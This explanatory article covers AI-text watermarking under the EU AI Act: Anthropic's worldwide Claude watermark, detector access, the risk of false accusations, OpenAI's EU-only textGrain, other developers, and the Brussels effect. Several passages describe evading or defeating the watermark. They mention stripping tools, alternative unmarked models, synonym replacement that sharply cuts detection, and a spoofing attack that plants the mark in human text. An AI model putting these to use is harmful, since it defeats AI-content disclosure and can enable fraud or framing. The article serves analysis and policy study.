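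Some people receive Claude's text without having chosen Claude. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note from the law firm Holland & Hart, quotes the lawyer and engineer Mauro Messias, who points out that the legal tools Harvey and Legora both use Claude "under the hood". A lawyer whose firm has bought one of them may file a watermarked document without having opened an Anthropic product.

Writers who only want help with a draft can keep the watermark out of it by asking Claude for a list of corrections and making the changes by hand, as several Slashdot commenters recommended. Rands in Repose lists critique among the tasks that produce a watermark. Claude's comments do contain one, but it enters the draft only if the writer pastes those comments in.

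Anyone who wants new text without a watermark can get it elsewhere. In August, Etzioni named xAI's Grok and open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, as alternatives without a watermark. Villarroya moved to Grok and the programming tool Cursor, and Rajtmajer said the watermark had prompted him to look at Chinese providers. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says strips the watermark from Claude's text. Meyer said he was protesting against how Claude does watermarking and didn't want to help anyone commit fraud.

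In August, customers could also avoid the watermark by staying on an older Claude model, but by early December Anthropic had added it to all the models on its list. The remaining ways to avoid it make the lack of an off switch less oppressive. They also weaken the argument for not having one, because a determined cheat will take the trouble to use another model, while an honest user who sees nothing to hide will not.

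### Tracing and exposure

Users also asked Anthropic whether a watermark could be traced back to them or their employer. The company replied that nothing in the watermark or the key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat.

The published method is consistent with this, because the calculation doesn't depend on who is typing. If all customers share a key, the detector can estimate only whether Claude was involved. A company could in principle give each customer a separate key and identify the customer by testing a text against every key. Anthropic's keys are secret, so users have to take its word that it doesn't do this.

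However, a watermark can cause trouble for someone even if it doesn't contain their name. A student's essay has the student's name at the top, and a client knows which freelancer delivered a report. The watermark adds evidence that Claude contributed to the work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), a post on an academic publishing blog, observes that the decision to disclose the use of AI is shifting away from the author. The users Business Insider interviewed mostly feared this, and Anthropic's promise about personal information doesn't relieve that fear.

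Users have a weak complaint against the watermark if they promised not to use AI. A client who pays for human work is entitled to know if a machine did it. Etzioni quotes Chris Best, the chief executive of the newsletter company Substack, who uses "Claudefishing" for the harm done to readers who unknowingly give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. But many people use Claude where no rule forbids it or requires them to mention it, and the watermark may reveal that legitimate choice to someone who thinks less of them for it.

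The exposure can also come years later. Etzioni gives the example of a first-year student whose essay will still be marked in her third year, when someone has a tool to read it. The transparency code makes this more likely, since a signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises older marks.

### A worldwide mark and a restricted detector

Anthropic marks everyone's text but lets only certain organisations check it. On 3 December Anthropic still described the detector as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and "select enterprises" with duties under the Act. An earlier version of Anthropic's help article listed "enterprises", so the company has since narrowed which businesses qualify, at least in its wording. Anyone can register interest through a form.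 The table shows how the list applies to some people who might want to check a text.

| Who wants to check | Access to the text detector |
|---|---|
| A newspaper in Paris | Can apply |
| A university in Toronto | Of an eligible type, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it must be in the EU |
| A digital-rights group in Nairobi | Not on the list |
| A Chicago company that sells a Claude-based product in the EU | Possible, if Anthropic selects it and it needs to check its own output |
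| A freelance writer in Toronto | None |

The freelance writer's text is watermarked under a European law that gives her no rights, and she can't find out before she delivers an article whether it would test positive. If an editor with access to the test accuses her of using Claude, she can't rerun it. ArentFox Schiff also objects that there is no independent way to confirm a result. Anthropic's public checker can't help her because it reads only the credentials in files.

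The restriction also protects her somewhat. Most of her clients can't use the detector either, so they can't check everything she sends and draw hasty conclusions. The code allows restricted access for this reason. A detector open to all would also let cheats keep rewriting and testing a text until the mark disappeared.

These are good reasons to keep amateurs from testing other people's writing, but they don't justify leaving an accused writer with no way to reply. Under the code, whoever runs a check can ask the provider for the result as a signed file. An accused writer should at least ask to see that file and ask how long the tested passage was.

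### False accusations

The worst error would be to accuse somebody who has never used Claude. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026), written before the explanatory post came out, John Gruber asked what would happen to a person who wrote an article by hand but quoted somebody else's marked text. He guessed that the mark might consist of invisible characters. The mark is actually in the wording, so quoting marked text copies the pattern, even if the person retypes it. One short quotation would hardly affect a long article's score, but an article made up largely of such quotations could test positive.

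People who write in a style that resembles an AI's are less likely to be wrongly flagged by Anthropic's detector than by ordinary AI-detection software such as Pangram, which checks for habits of phrasing that people can share with a chatbot. Anthropic's detector checks whether text matches a secret key, and UNU, following Goedecke, points out that a human writer could match the key only by accident.

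False positives happen, and how often depends on where Anthropic sets the detection threshold. Anthropic hasn't published the rate, and neither its post of 14 August nor the help-centre article of 3 December gives a detection rate or a minimum text length for a reliable result.

Suppose the detector catches 80% of essays written by Claude and wrongly flags 1% of all others. The chance that a flagged essay is Claude's depends on both these rates and how many students used Claude, so a teacher can't assume it is 99%. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 essays.

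| | 100 essays are Claude's | 10 essays are Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's essays that the detector flags | 80 | 8 |
| Other essays that it flags | 9 | About 10 |
| All flagged essays | 89 | About 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 90% | About 45% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, Claude wrote so few of the essays that false flags on the other 990 outnumber correct flags, so a flagged student is more likely than not to be innocent. If the false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, about 99% of the flags in that column would be correct. Without the real rate, a school can't tell which of these situations it is in.

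Repeated checks raise the risk for each student. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who hands in 30 unaided essays over a degree would have about a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

A correct flag can also lead to an unfair accusation. Suppose 20 of the 80 students correctly flagged in the first column had written their own essays and used Claude only to translate them, as their course allowed. Then 60 of the 89 flagged students, about two-thirds, broke a rule.

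Someone could also frame a writer deliberately. UNU cites ETH Zurich researchers who sent a watermarked model many queries, inferred its pattern from the answers, and could then put that pattern into human-written text. They succeeded more than 80% of the time and spent less than $50. UNU doesn't report a test of this attack on Claude or SynthID-Text, so the research is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a weakness in Anthropic's system.

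### How lawyers advise reading a detected mark

Anthropic warns that a mark is "not fully conclusive" and doesn't show that Claude was the original author. UNU worries most that a professor, a hiring manager or a court will act on a result without having read this warning.

Law firms have given their clients much the same warning. Holland & Hart suggests that the watermark could become an audit tool but not an authorship test. Some American judges require lawyers to disclose any help from AI, some require them to certify that they have checked AI-generated material, and others rely on the general duty to stand behind what they file. If a judge who requires disclosure learns that a brief contains Claude's watermark, the judge can reasonably ask the lawyer why she didn't disclose Claude's help. But the mark can't show whether Claude did the research and built the argument or only polished her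 sentences.

A mark in a published text also doesn't show that anyone has broken the EU's labelling rules. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the public-interest topics covered by those rules don't automatically include ordinary marketing or messages to individual clients.

Holland & Hart and ArentFox Schiff recommend keeping records of how people used AI in a piece of work. Saved drafts and a note of what Claude was asked to do can show this, which a detector can't. ArentFox Schiff adds that these records help with US copyright applications, which must disclose AI-generated material and describe the human author's contribution. A watermark might become evidence in an authorship dispute, but the firm stresses that it doesn't settle who owns the work or how much weight a court should give to a probabilistic result.

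## What the other signatories did

When Anthropic explained its watermark to users in August 2026, it wrote that other major developers had signed the same code and "will be implementing their own watermarks". Those developers had already committed to watermarking longer texts in the EU by signing Section 1 of the code, so Anthropic was only predicting that they would keep that commitment. It didn't say whether they would watermark text worldwide, which a US customer who disliked Claude's watermark would have wanted to know. In October, OpenAI announced that it would not watermark ChatGPT's text in the US by default.

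### OpenAI's plan of 5 October

OpenAI said it would start watermarking text over the following weeks for eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its programming agent. The watermark would apply on every plan, but "in the EU only", according to a passage Reece (2026) quoted on his blog. API customers in any country could turn it on from the same day for selected models, but it would be off by default. According to Rijo, OpenAI did not name those models or say what makes ChatGPT or Codex output eligible. So it is unclear how OpenAI treats, for example, a French subscriber visiting New York.

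Approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, and OpenAI would decide case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI kept it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

OpenAI said it was starting in one region to leave "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". It also described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and wrote that views about its benefits and responsible uses were still developing. Anthropic, by contrast, had said that it lacked a durable way to limit its watermark to a region. Both companies said they were describing their policy "at launch", so either could still change it.

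OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to turn its watermark on by default only in the EU. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had debated a text watermark for about two years and had had one ready for about a year. Search Engine Journal reported at the time that almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey had said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text. Limiting the default to the EU limits that risk to where the law leaves OpenAI little choice. However, OpenAI didn't mention this reason in October, and surveys are a poor guide to whether users will actually leave.

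OpenAI is less cautious about marking images and audio than text. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024, added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026, and extended that watermark to audio in July. It did not say any of these steps were limited to the EU, and anyone can use its checking tool for images and audio. OpenAI says it treats text differently because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it.

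### How far the rollout has gone

In early September, a month after the duty to mark began, OpenAI's guidance for customers on the AI Act still listed watermarks only for images and audio. This may not have been a breach, because ChatGPT had been on the market for years. If OpenAI counts it as one continuing system, the transition period gave it until 2 December to comply. Anthropic treats each new model as a separate system, so it couldn't rely on that period for its September launches.

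API customers have been able to use OpenAI's watermark since 5 October. For ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, OpenAI has only promised a rollout within weeks. In mid-November, its provenance page still carried the October notice that the company was expanding its work to text in the EU, and didn't report that the rollout was complete. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by researchers at Meta, says that OpenAI "deploys" its watermark, but this would be true even if only API customers could use it. Ordinary ChatGPT users in the EU can't check by testing a text, because OpenAI restricts access to the detector.

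### How textGrain works

OpenAI published a technical report on its method, textGrain, on the day of the announcement (*textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*). Li Xiang, the report's first author and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the idea in an interview with China Science Daily (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

The method addresses a weakness of Aaronson's original scheme, in which the key and the preceding text fully determine the next token, so a model with a fixed key gives the same answer whenever somebody repeats a question. textGrain lets the key influence each choice only up to a set limit and leaves the rest to chance. The limit, which OpenAI's researchers call the entropy budget, is a share of the token's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the token is.

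In Li's example, a model is equally likely to describe today's weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across all keys stays at 50%. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the key removes about 12% of the entropy in this example, whereas Aaronson's rule would remove all of it.

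A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Sander and colleagues describe the full procedure, as do Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*.

1. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into groups. It also fills a table with pseudorandom scores, with one row for each group and several columns.
2. It spreads each group's probability over the columns so that the average score is as high as possible. Each group's total must stay as the model set it, and the link between groups and columns must stay within the entropy budget.
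3. It uses the key to pick a column, and then draws a group and a token with fresh randomness, following the probabilities in that column.

The second step is a problem in optimal transport, which began as the study of how to move goods at the lowest cost. Sander and colleagues found that solving it took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down one. To check a text, the detector rebuilds the tables from the key, looks up the score for each token, and adds the scores in the same logarithmic form as in Aaronson's scheme.

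### What OpenAI's detector catches

OpenAI tested the detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. The table combines its figures as Rijo and 樊 report them.

| Text | Share of watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Mathematics | "Substantially lower" |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, no changes | 92% |
| Editing test, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
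| Editing test, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

OpenAI's detector misses about one in five psychology texts near the code's 200-token limit, a miss rate the code allows. In the text of OpenAI's announcement, Rijo found no percentages for mathematics, where the model has little choice of words.

The drop after editing is steeper than the share of changed words suggests because textGrain, like SynthID-Text, scores each token against the tokens just before it, so a replaced word also spoils the scores of the next few. By a rough calculation, if each replacement spoiled only its own score, the detector would still have caught about two-thirds of the texts after a quarter of the words had changed. Synonyms scattered through a text therefore weaken the watermark much more than one rewritten paragraph of the same total length. Li told 樊 that the watermark is mainly useful against people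 who copy and paste AI text unchanged.

He also warned that settings tuned on English don't carry over directly to Chinese, which needs its own entropy budget. OpenAI may face a milder version of the same problem in some of the EU's 24 official languages.

Two outside researchers, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, who also work at the University of Pennsylvania, have found a further weakness in textGrain, OpenAI's watermark. They studied texts in which editing has removed most of the watermark. They assume that as the number of tokens *n* grows, the share of tokens that still carry the watermark shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*p*), and the language model's freedom of choice shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*q*). A detector can find textGrain only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2. For Aaronson's scheme, it is enough that *p* + *q*/2 is below 1/2, so a lack of choice counts twice as heavily against textGrain.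 With *p* = 0.35 and *q* = 0.2, for example, a detector can still find Aaronson's watermark but not textGrain.

They trace the problem to the table's fixed number of columns, not to the entropy budget itself, and show that detection becomes easier if the number of columns grows with the text. These results are about very long texts and don't give an error rate for a school essay.

OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. Sander and colleagues published comparison figures, using 200-token answers from a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times stricter than OpenAI's. Because a stronger watermark usually makes repeated answers more alike, they compared the methods at settings that produced equally varied answers.

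| Method | Developer | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Google | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | Meta | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | Meta | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, SynthID-Text and textGrain did equally well, and TextSeal2's lead of two points is within the margin of error. The methods differ much more with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them and replaces those it rejects. With the older methods, the replacements either lose the watermark or carry it under a different key, which weakens the signal. OpenAI's version of textGrain for speculative decoding reached 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

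These rates are higher than OpenAI's, despite the stricter threshold, possibly because a small model leaves more choice of words than ChatGPT's models do. The figures for SynthID-Text don't apply directly to Claude either, because Anthropic's settings are unknown.

### Google

Google had a text watermark in Gemini two years before the code existed, so Anthropic's prediction about other developers had already come true for Google. In the company's public statement on signing, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) mentioned SynthID and Content Credentials but did not mention text or regions. Massin, who heads Google's relations with the EU institutions, also worried that overlapping AI labels would confuse people.

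Sander and colleagues confirmed in October that Google's SynthID-Text watermark runs in Gemini. Google doesn't seem to have published a list of the countries or products the watermark covers, comparable to Anthropic's help-centre article. Google introduced the watermark when no EU rule required one, so it probably isn't limited to the EU.

Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so any developer can watermark their own model's text. Without Google's key, though, they can't check text for Gemini's watermark.

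### Meta, Mistral and Microsoft

Meta confirmed its signature in July. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), its head of European public policy wrote about photorealistic media and a research tool for recognising images made with Meta AI. He did not mention watermarks in text or where Meta would apply them.

Meta's researchers have nevertheless developed two text watermarks. TextSeal2 lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that use such methods, but says of Meta only that "we released TextSeal". This leaves open whether text from the Meta AI assistant carries a watermark.

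TextSeal2 could also help with the complaint that ordinary readers can't check a text. It combines two keys, one of which the operator can publish. Anyone could then run a weaker test with the public key, while the operator kept the other to run a full check and detect attempts to tamper with the public signal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers anything like this for text.

The French developer Mistral published its own method on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. Its paper, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, builds on Aaronson's rule and restores variety by choosing one of several secret sets of keys at random for each request. In Mistral's tests, the detector found 91% to 95% of 256-token watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Mistral and Meta each found their own method to be the best in their own tests, so a neutral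 comparison would be welcome.

The date and the attention to serving speed suggest that Mistral built the method for its products, but the summary doesn't mention any product or region. Mistral also offers open models, and anyone who downloads and runs one can leave the watermark out.

The clearest information Microsoft has published is about media other than text. Its help page for Microsoft 365, its office software, describes a setting that adds a visible or audible notice to AI-generated images, video and audio. Users have to turn the setting on, and it doesn't cover text. Text from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, could still carry an invisible watermark, which would need no such setting. Microsoft does supply watermarked text when customers rent Claude through Microsoft Foundry.

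### Developers that did not sign

The European Commission's list of 18 November also includes Cohere and Aleph Alpha, two smaller developers of language models, under Section 1. Several larger companies are not on the list, including Amazon, Apple, IBM, Nvidia and xAI from the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot from China.

The duty under the Act also applies to non-signatories, so a missing signature doesn't mean that a company leaves its output unmarked. Massin names Apple and Nvidia among Google's partners for SynthID but doesn't specify the kind of content. Amazon distributes watermarked text whenever a customer uses a current Claude model on Bedrock.

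The Chinese developers must also follow domestic rules. According to 樊, China requires providers to put an invisible label in the metadata of AI-generated files, containing details such as the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Such metadata would not serve as a text watermark under the EU code.

There is no clear public account of what these companies do with chatbot text in the EU. Etzioni described Grok as having no watermark, but that was in August, when the transition period was still running.

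### Anthropic's prediction in December

Four months after Anthropic made its prediction, OpenAI is the only other large signatory known to have announced a new text watermark for its products. Google already had one. Meta and Mistral have published methods they could use, and Microsoft's position on text watermarking is unclear. All three may have begun watermarking without announcing it, and the public has no detector to check with.

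OpenAI's plan fits the wording of Anthropic's prediction but does little to reassure Anthropic's customers outside the EU. An American who leaves Claude for ChatGPT because of the watermark will get unmarked text by default, and an American company that builds on OpenAI's API can decide whether to mark its text. A subscriber in Berlin has much less to gain from switching if OpenAI has completed its rollout.

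The table shows the position in early December 2026, as far as the companies have made it public.

| Company | Signed Section 1 | Text watermark | Region | User control | Detector access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, on all listed Claude models | Worldwide | None | Private preview for eligible organisations and selected businesses |
| OpenAI | Yes | Available in the API; announced for ChatGPT and Codex, completion not confirmed | EU by default; API option in any country | API customers choose; no off switch reported for the apps | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
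| Google | Yes | Yes, in Gemini | Not stated; probably not limited to the EU | Not stated | Not stated for Gemini's text |
| Meta | Yes | Methods published; use in products not confirmed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral | Yes | Method published on 2 December; use in products not confirmed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Unclear for its own products; Claude's watermark in Foundry | Unclear; worldwide for Claude in Foundry | Unclear; none for Claude in Foundry | Unclear; Anthropic's detector for Claude's text |
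| Amazon, Apple, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | Unclear for their own models; Claude's watermark on Amazon Bedrock | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

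## Whether this is a case of the Brussels effect

Anthropic's decision fits what legal scholars call the Brussels effect, in which an EU rule spreads abroad without being legally required there. Neither the AI Act nor the transparency code clearly required Anthropic to mark text in most of the world. When its plans became public in August, many people nevertheless read them as forced by the EU, as Euronews did in *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026), which also had the headline "EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide". OpenAI's decision to watermark by default only in the EU suggests that the effect was weak and depended heavily on the company.

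### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*, which she expanded into a book in 2020. She argued that the EU can set the rules for much of world commerce without treaties or the cooperation of other states.

In the de facto Brussels effect, a company changes its product to sell it in the EU, then sells the same version everywhere. No other country has to change its laws. In the de jure effect, other states adopt rules like the EU's.

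When companies follow an EU rule worldwide, this can lead other governments to adopt it. According to *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of Bradford's article, companies that already bear the cost of an EU rule often lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors that don't export. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about her book, Bradford added that countries with less experienced agencies can easily copy EU rules because the rules are detailed and exist in many languages.

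Bradford's theory has five conditions:

1. **Market size.** The EU has so many prosperous consumers that few global companies can afford to leave.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Its institutions have the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. **Strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell the same product under laxer ones.
4. **Inelastic targets.** The EU mostly regulates consumer markets, and consumers don't move abroad to escape a rule. Investors can move their money much more easily.
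5. **Non-divisibility.** The company can't keep different standards in different markets, or doesn't find it worthwhile.

Market size, regulatory capacity, strict rules and inelasticity explain why a company obeys the EU in Europe, but not why it would do the same elsewhere. This is why Bradford says that non-divisibility is analytically the most important condition in the theory.

### Why both companies complied in Europe

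Anthropic could have avoided the rule by withdrawing Claude from the EU, but watermarking was far too small a burden to justify that. Bradford weighs the value of a market against the cost of adapting to its rules. For example, an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers because they sold almost no cars in the EU. It changed the practices of Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which had many European customers. Anthropic also has European customers, and its watermarking method barely slows a model down.

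The EU also had the capacity to turn a vague law into something engineers could build, and did so partly with the industry's help. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a Euractiv report in which Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said major providers had taken part in discussions of the 200-token threshold. Bradford considers the power to impose sanctions essential, and the AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. The duty was only four months old in early December, though, so it is too soon to say how firmly the Office will enforce it for text.

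Strictness is more complicated. The EU's demands on text go well beyond those of California, whose law doesn't cover text at all. But Article 50(2) leaves the choice of technique open, and the specific requirement to watermark ordinary text comes from a code that companies can decline to sign. Anthropic therefore extended beyond Europe a technique that the Act itself didn't prescribe, whereas Bradford's main examples are binding rules.

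The condition about inelastic targets holds within the EU. Few people will leave the EU to get unmarked text, and Anthropic can't avoid the Act's duty by moving its offices or servers, because the duty depends on where it offers Claude.

Customers outside the EU have much more choice. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how the AI Act might spread, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) also consider demand there. If foreign customers would leave over a change the EU requires, the company has a reason to keep selling them the old version. An American who dislikes Claude's watermark can switch to Grok, an open-weight model or, since October, ChatGPT.

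OpenAI had already held back an earlier text watermark for fear of losing customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* described another concern, that a watermark might harm people who used ChatGPT for harmless purposes, such as non-native English speakers.

### Why they chose differently elsewhere

The EU's power as a regulator is not enough to explain Anthropic's decision to watermark worldwide, because OpenAI faced the same law, signed the same section of the same code and sells to the same European market, yet did not do the same. The difference must come from how each company judged the disadvantages of offering a separate version in Europe.

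Bradford describes several reasons why a company might apply one standard everywhere. The table sets them against what is known about Claude.

| Reason for a single standard | Bradford's example | Claude's text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | If the EU prohibits a merger, the companies can't complete it elsewhere | Weak: the Act doesn't clearly cover text used outside the EU, but an American user's text may end up there |
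| Technical | Google changed its data practices worldwide because it had difficulty separating EU data | Mixed: software can switch the mark on or off, but often can't tell where the readers are |
| Economic | One production process costs less than several | Moderate: a single version avoids location checks and the records to defend them |
| Reputational | A company wants a uniform brand, or wants customers to associate it with high standards | Little evidence: Anthropic didn't present worldwide marking as a benefit to users |

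No single row explains Anthropic's decision. The doubt about text that crosses borders makes the technical problem worse, and solving it would cost money.

Bradford acknowledges that these categories overlap. Her example is an EU rule that made airlines buy emission permits for the whole flight to a European airport. An airline flying from San Francisco to London could technically have divided the flight by stopping on an Atlantic island, so that only the last leg counted. But this would have been commercially unattractive because the journey would have taken longer and attracted fewer passengers.

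Watermarking Claude's output only in the EU was possible in much the same sense. Anthropic could have relied on account settings and on what its business customers told it, and accepted that it would mark some texts wrongly. It said it lacked a "durable" method, which is a judgement about how good a method has to be.

OpenAI reached a different judgement. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported that the company would watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers choose. OpenAI also has users who travel and American customers who send reports to Berlin. It hasn't announced a solution to those problems, and seems to have accepted a rough rule that will sometimes give the wrong result.

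A correspondent had argued to Raschka that a provider had to mark everything to comply reliably, but OpenAI evidently didn't share that view. The AI Office could still disagree with OpenAI, for instance if unmarked text from its API became common in Europe.

Anthropic also needed a working watermark sooner, for its September launches, while OpenAI may have had until 2 December for ChatGPT. That may have given OpenAI enough time to build a regional default. If lack of time was the main obstacle to Anthropic doing the same, its watermark could become regional as well.

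OpenAI's history is also the best evidence of what the law changed. The company had a text watermark and chose not to use it. Once the duty applied, OpenAI planned to use one by default only in the EU. The rule therefore seems to have changed OpenAI's policy in the EU but not elsewhere, except that API customers in other regions can now choose to use watermarking.

A practice that follows an EU rule worldwide counts as a Brussels effect only if the company would have acted differently without the rule. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* points out that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, two years before the duty in Article 50(2) applied. The duty is therefore unlikely to explain Google's watermarking, so Google's example can't settle the question. The same caution applies to the Content Credentials that OpenAI has attached to images since 2024.

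Anthropic passes that test. It had released no model with a text watermark before the duty applied, and it gave the AI Act as its reason for adding one. It is the only large developer known to have started watermarking text worldwide because of the EU.

### Chemicals, DVDs and genetically modified crops

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, is a clear earlier case of companies adopting an EU standard worldwide. It applies to every company that sells chemicals in the EU. According to Bradford, many American manufacturers found it too expensive to develop different products for different markets. Dow announced that all its products would comply with REACH, wherever they were sold. Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used one safety standard for 95% of its production.

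A chemical company that makes two versions of a product needs two recipes and perhaps two production lines, and it pays for them again with every batch. Anthropic needs only one model and a setting that turns the watermark on or off, so it saves much less by having one version. It mainly avoids the work of deciding who gets watermarked text, which would become easier if the AI Office published a simple rule. Chemical companies therefore have a stronger economic reason to follow REACH worldwide than Anthropic has to apply the watermark worldwide.

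Film distributors, by contrast, divided the DVD market by region. They put region codes on their discs, which let them set different release dates, prices and content restrictions in different parts of the world. This was cheap because players checked the code and normally wouldn't play a disc from the wrong region. Bradford gives cars as another example, since manufacturers use different technologies to meet different regional emission standards.

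Text isn't checked when it arrives in another country. A paragraph that Claude writes in Chicago can be read in Berlin, and by then it is too late to add the watermark. OpenAI can divide its market by where users seem to be, but it can't stop unmarked text from entering Europe.

Genetically modified crops are a closer comparison. American farmers could grow EU-approved varieties for export and other varieties for customers at home, but they would have to keep the fields apart, stop pollen from drifting between them, and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers avoid this work by growing only EU-approved varieties.

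Anthropic's choice resembles that of farmers who grow only one kind of crop to prevent mixing. A consultant might forward an unmarked report to Berlin, much as pollen drifts between fields, and the simplest protection is to produce no unmarked text at all. OpenAI's approach is more like that of a farmer who grows both kinds and accepts a little mixing.

The comparison also suggests why the risk was tolerable for OpenAI. A buyer can test a cargo of maize and find the unapproved variety, but a detector can't show that an unmarked text found in Berlin came from ChatGPT, because it relies on the watermark. Regulators would therefore find it hard to prove individual failures, although they could still test OpenAI's products directly or demand its records.

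### What researchers predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's draft of the AI Act four years before Anthropic's decision. They thought both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law, and expected the de facto effect mainly for some "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. High-risk systems, as the Commission defined them, made up an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market.

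They were less confident that the draft's transparency rules would have a worldwide effect. A company could comply by adding a small notice telling customers they were talking to an AI, and could use IP addresses to show it only in the EU. Because a separate EU version would cost so little, they considered a worldwide effect "plausible" only if customers came to see disclosure as a sign that a company was trustworthy. They saw a modest chance that companies would also display tags on AI-generated content elsewhere, since removing them might look dishonest. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, whom they cite, thought a worldwide effect of the transparency rules more likely.

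The study also lists the most common reasons a Brussels effect might not occur. The list covers AI products in general, but it works well for text watermarks.

| Reason to expect no worldwide effect | Does it apply to text watermarks? |
|---|---|
| The industry, or compliance within it, is already regional | No. Developers sell largely the same models in many countries |
| Compliance doesn't require a change early in development | Yes. The software adds the mark while the model writes |
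| Extending compliance abroad is expensive, even once the company complies in the EU | Mostly no. The computing cost is tiny, but some customers may leave |
| Customers abroad don't see compliance as a sign of quality | Largely yes. The most vocal users saw the watermark as a defect |

The table gives a mixed forecast, and the companies made different decisions. OpenAI acted much as Siegmann and Anderljung would have expected, since it could limit the mark to one region and had reason to fear that customers elsewhere would object. Anthropic adopted a worldwide mark, but not because disclosure had become popular. Its users complained about the watermark, and Anthropic told them it was still looking for ways to limit the mark.

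Part of the explanation is that the law changed after 2022. The draft mainly required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system or with realistic AI-made images, audio or video. The final Act also required a machine-readable mark and extended the rules to text. A company can decide at each page visit whether to show a notice, but a text watermark stays in the text permanently, wherever it goes. Siegmann and Anderljung's point about IP addresses was sound for notices but applies less well to watermarks.

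Another suggestion in their study fits Anthropic better. They wrote that developers of general-purpose models might comply with EU rules by default so that other companies could build compliant products on them. They were writing about the high-risk rules, but the argument is even stronger for text watermarks. A firm that uses Claude through the API can't add this kind of watermark itself, because it doesn't control how the model picks each token. If Anthropic doesn't add it, the firm has to find another technique.

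This explains why Anthropic would make the watermark available to businesses everywhere, but not why it made the watermark compulsory, since OpenAI meets the same need by making its watermark optional.

Several commentators in 2026 expected more uniformity than has emerged so far. In August, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to apply their measures worldwide, but OpenAI's October plan differed from that forecast. The law firm ArentFox Schiff was more cautious, writing that the EU had moved first but that companies' compliance decisions would shape what happened globally. It also warned that other jurisdictions might take different positions, which could lead providers to change their terms quickly.

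### Marking laws outside the EU

If other governments required the same watermark, Anthropic's decision might have little to do with the EU. Laws in California and China also deal with marking AI-generated content, but neither gives Anthropic a good reason to watermark Claude's text.

| Law | Covers text? | Could it explain Claude's text watermark? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), with the transparency code | Yes, and the code requires a watermark in longer texts | Yes, and Anthropic gives it as the reason |
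| California's AI Transparency Act | No, only images, video and audio | No |
| China's labelling rules | Yes, but the invisible label goes in a file's metadata | Very unlikely |

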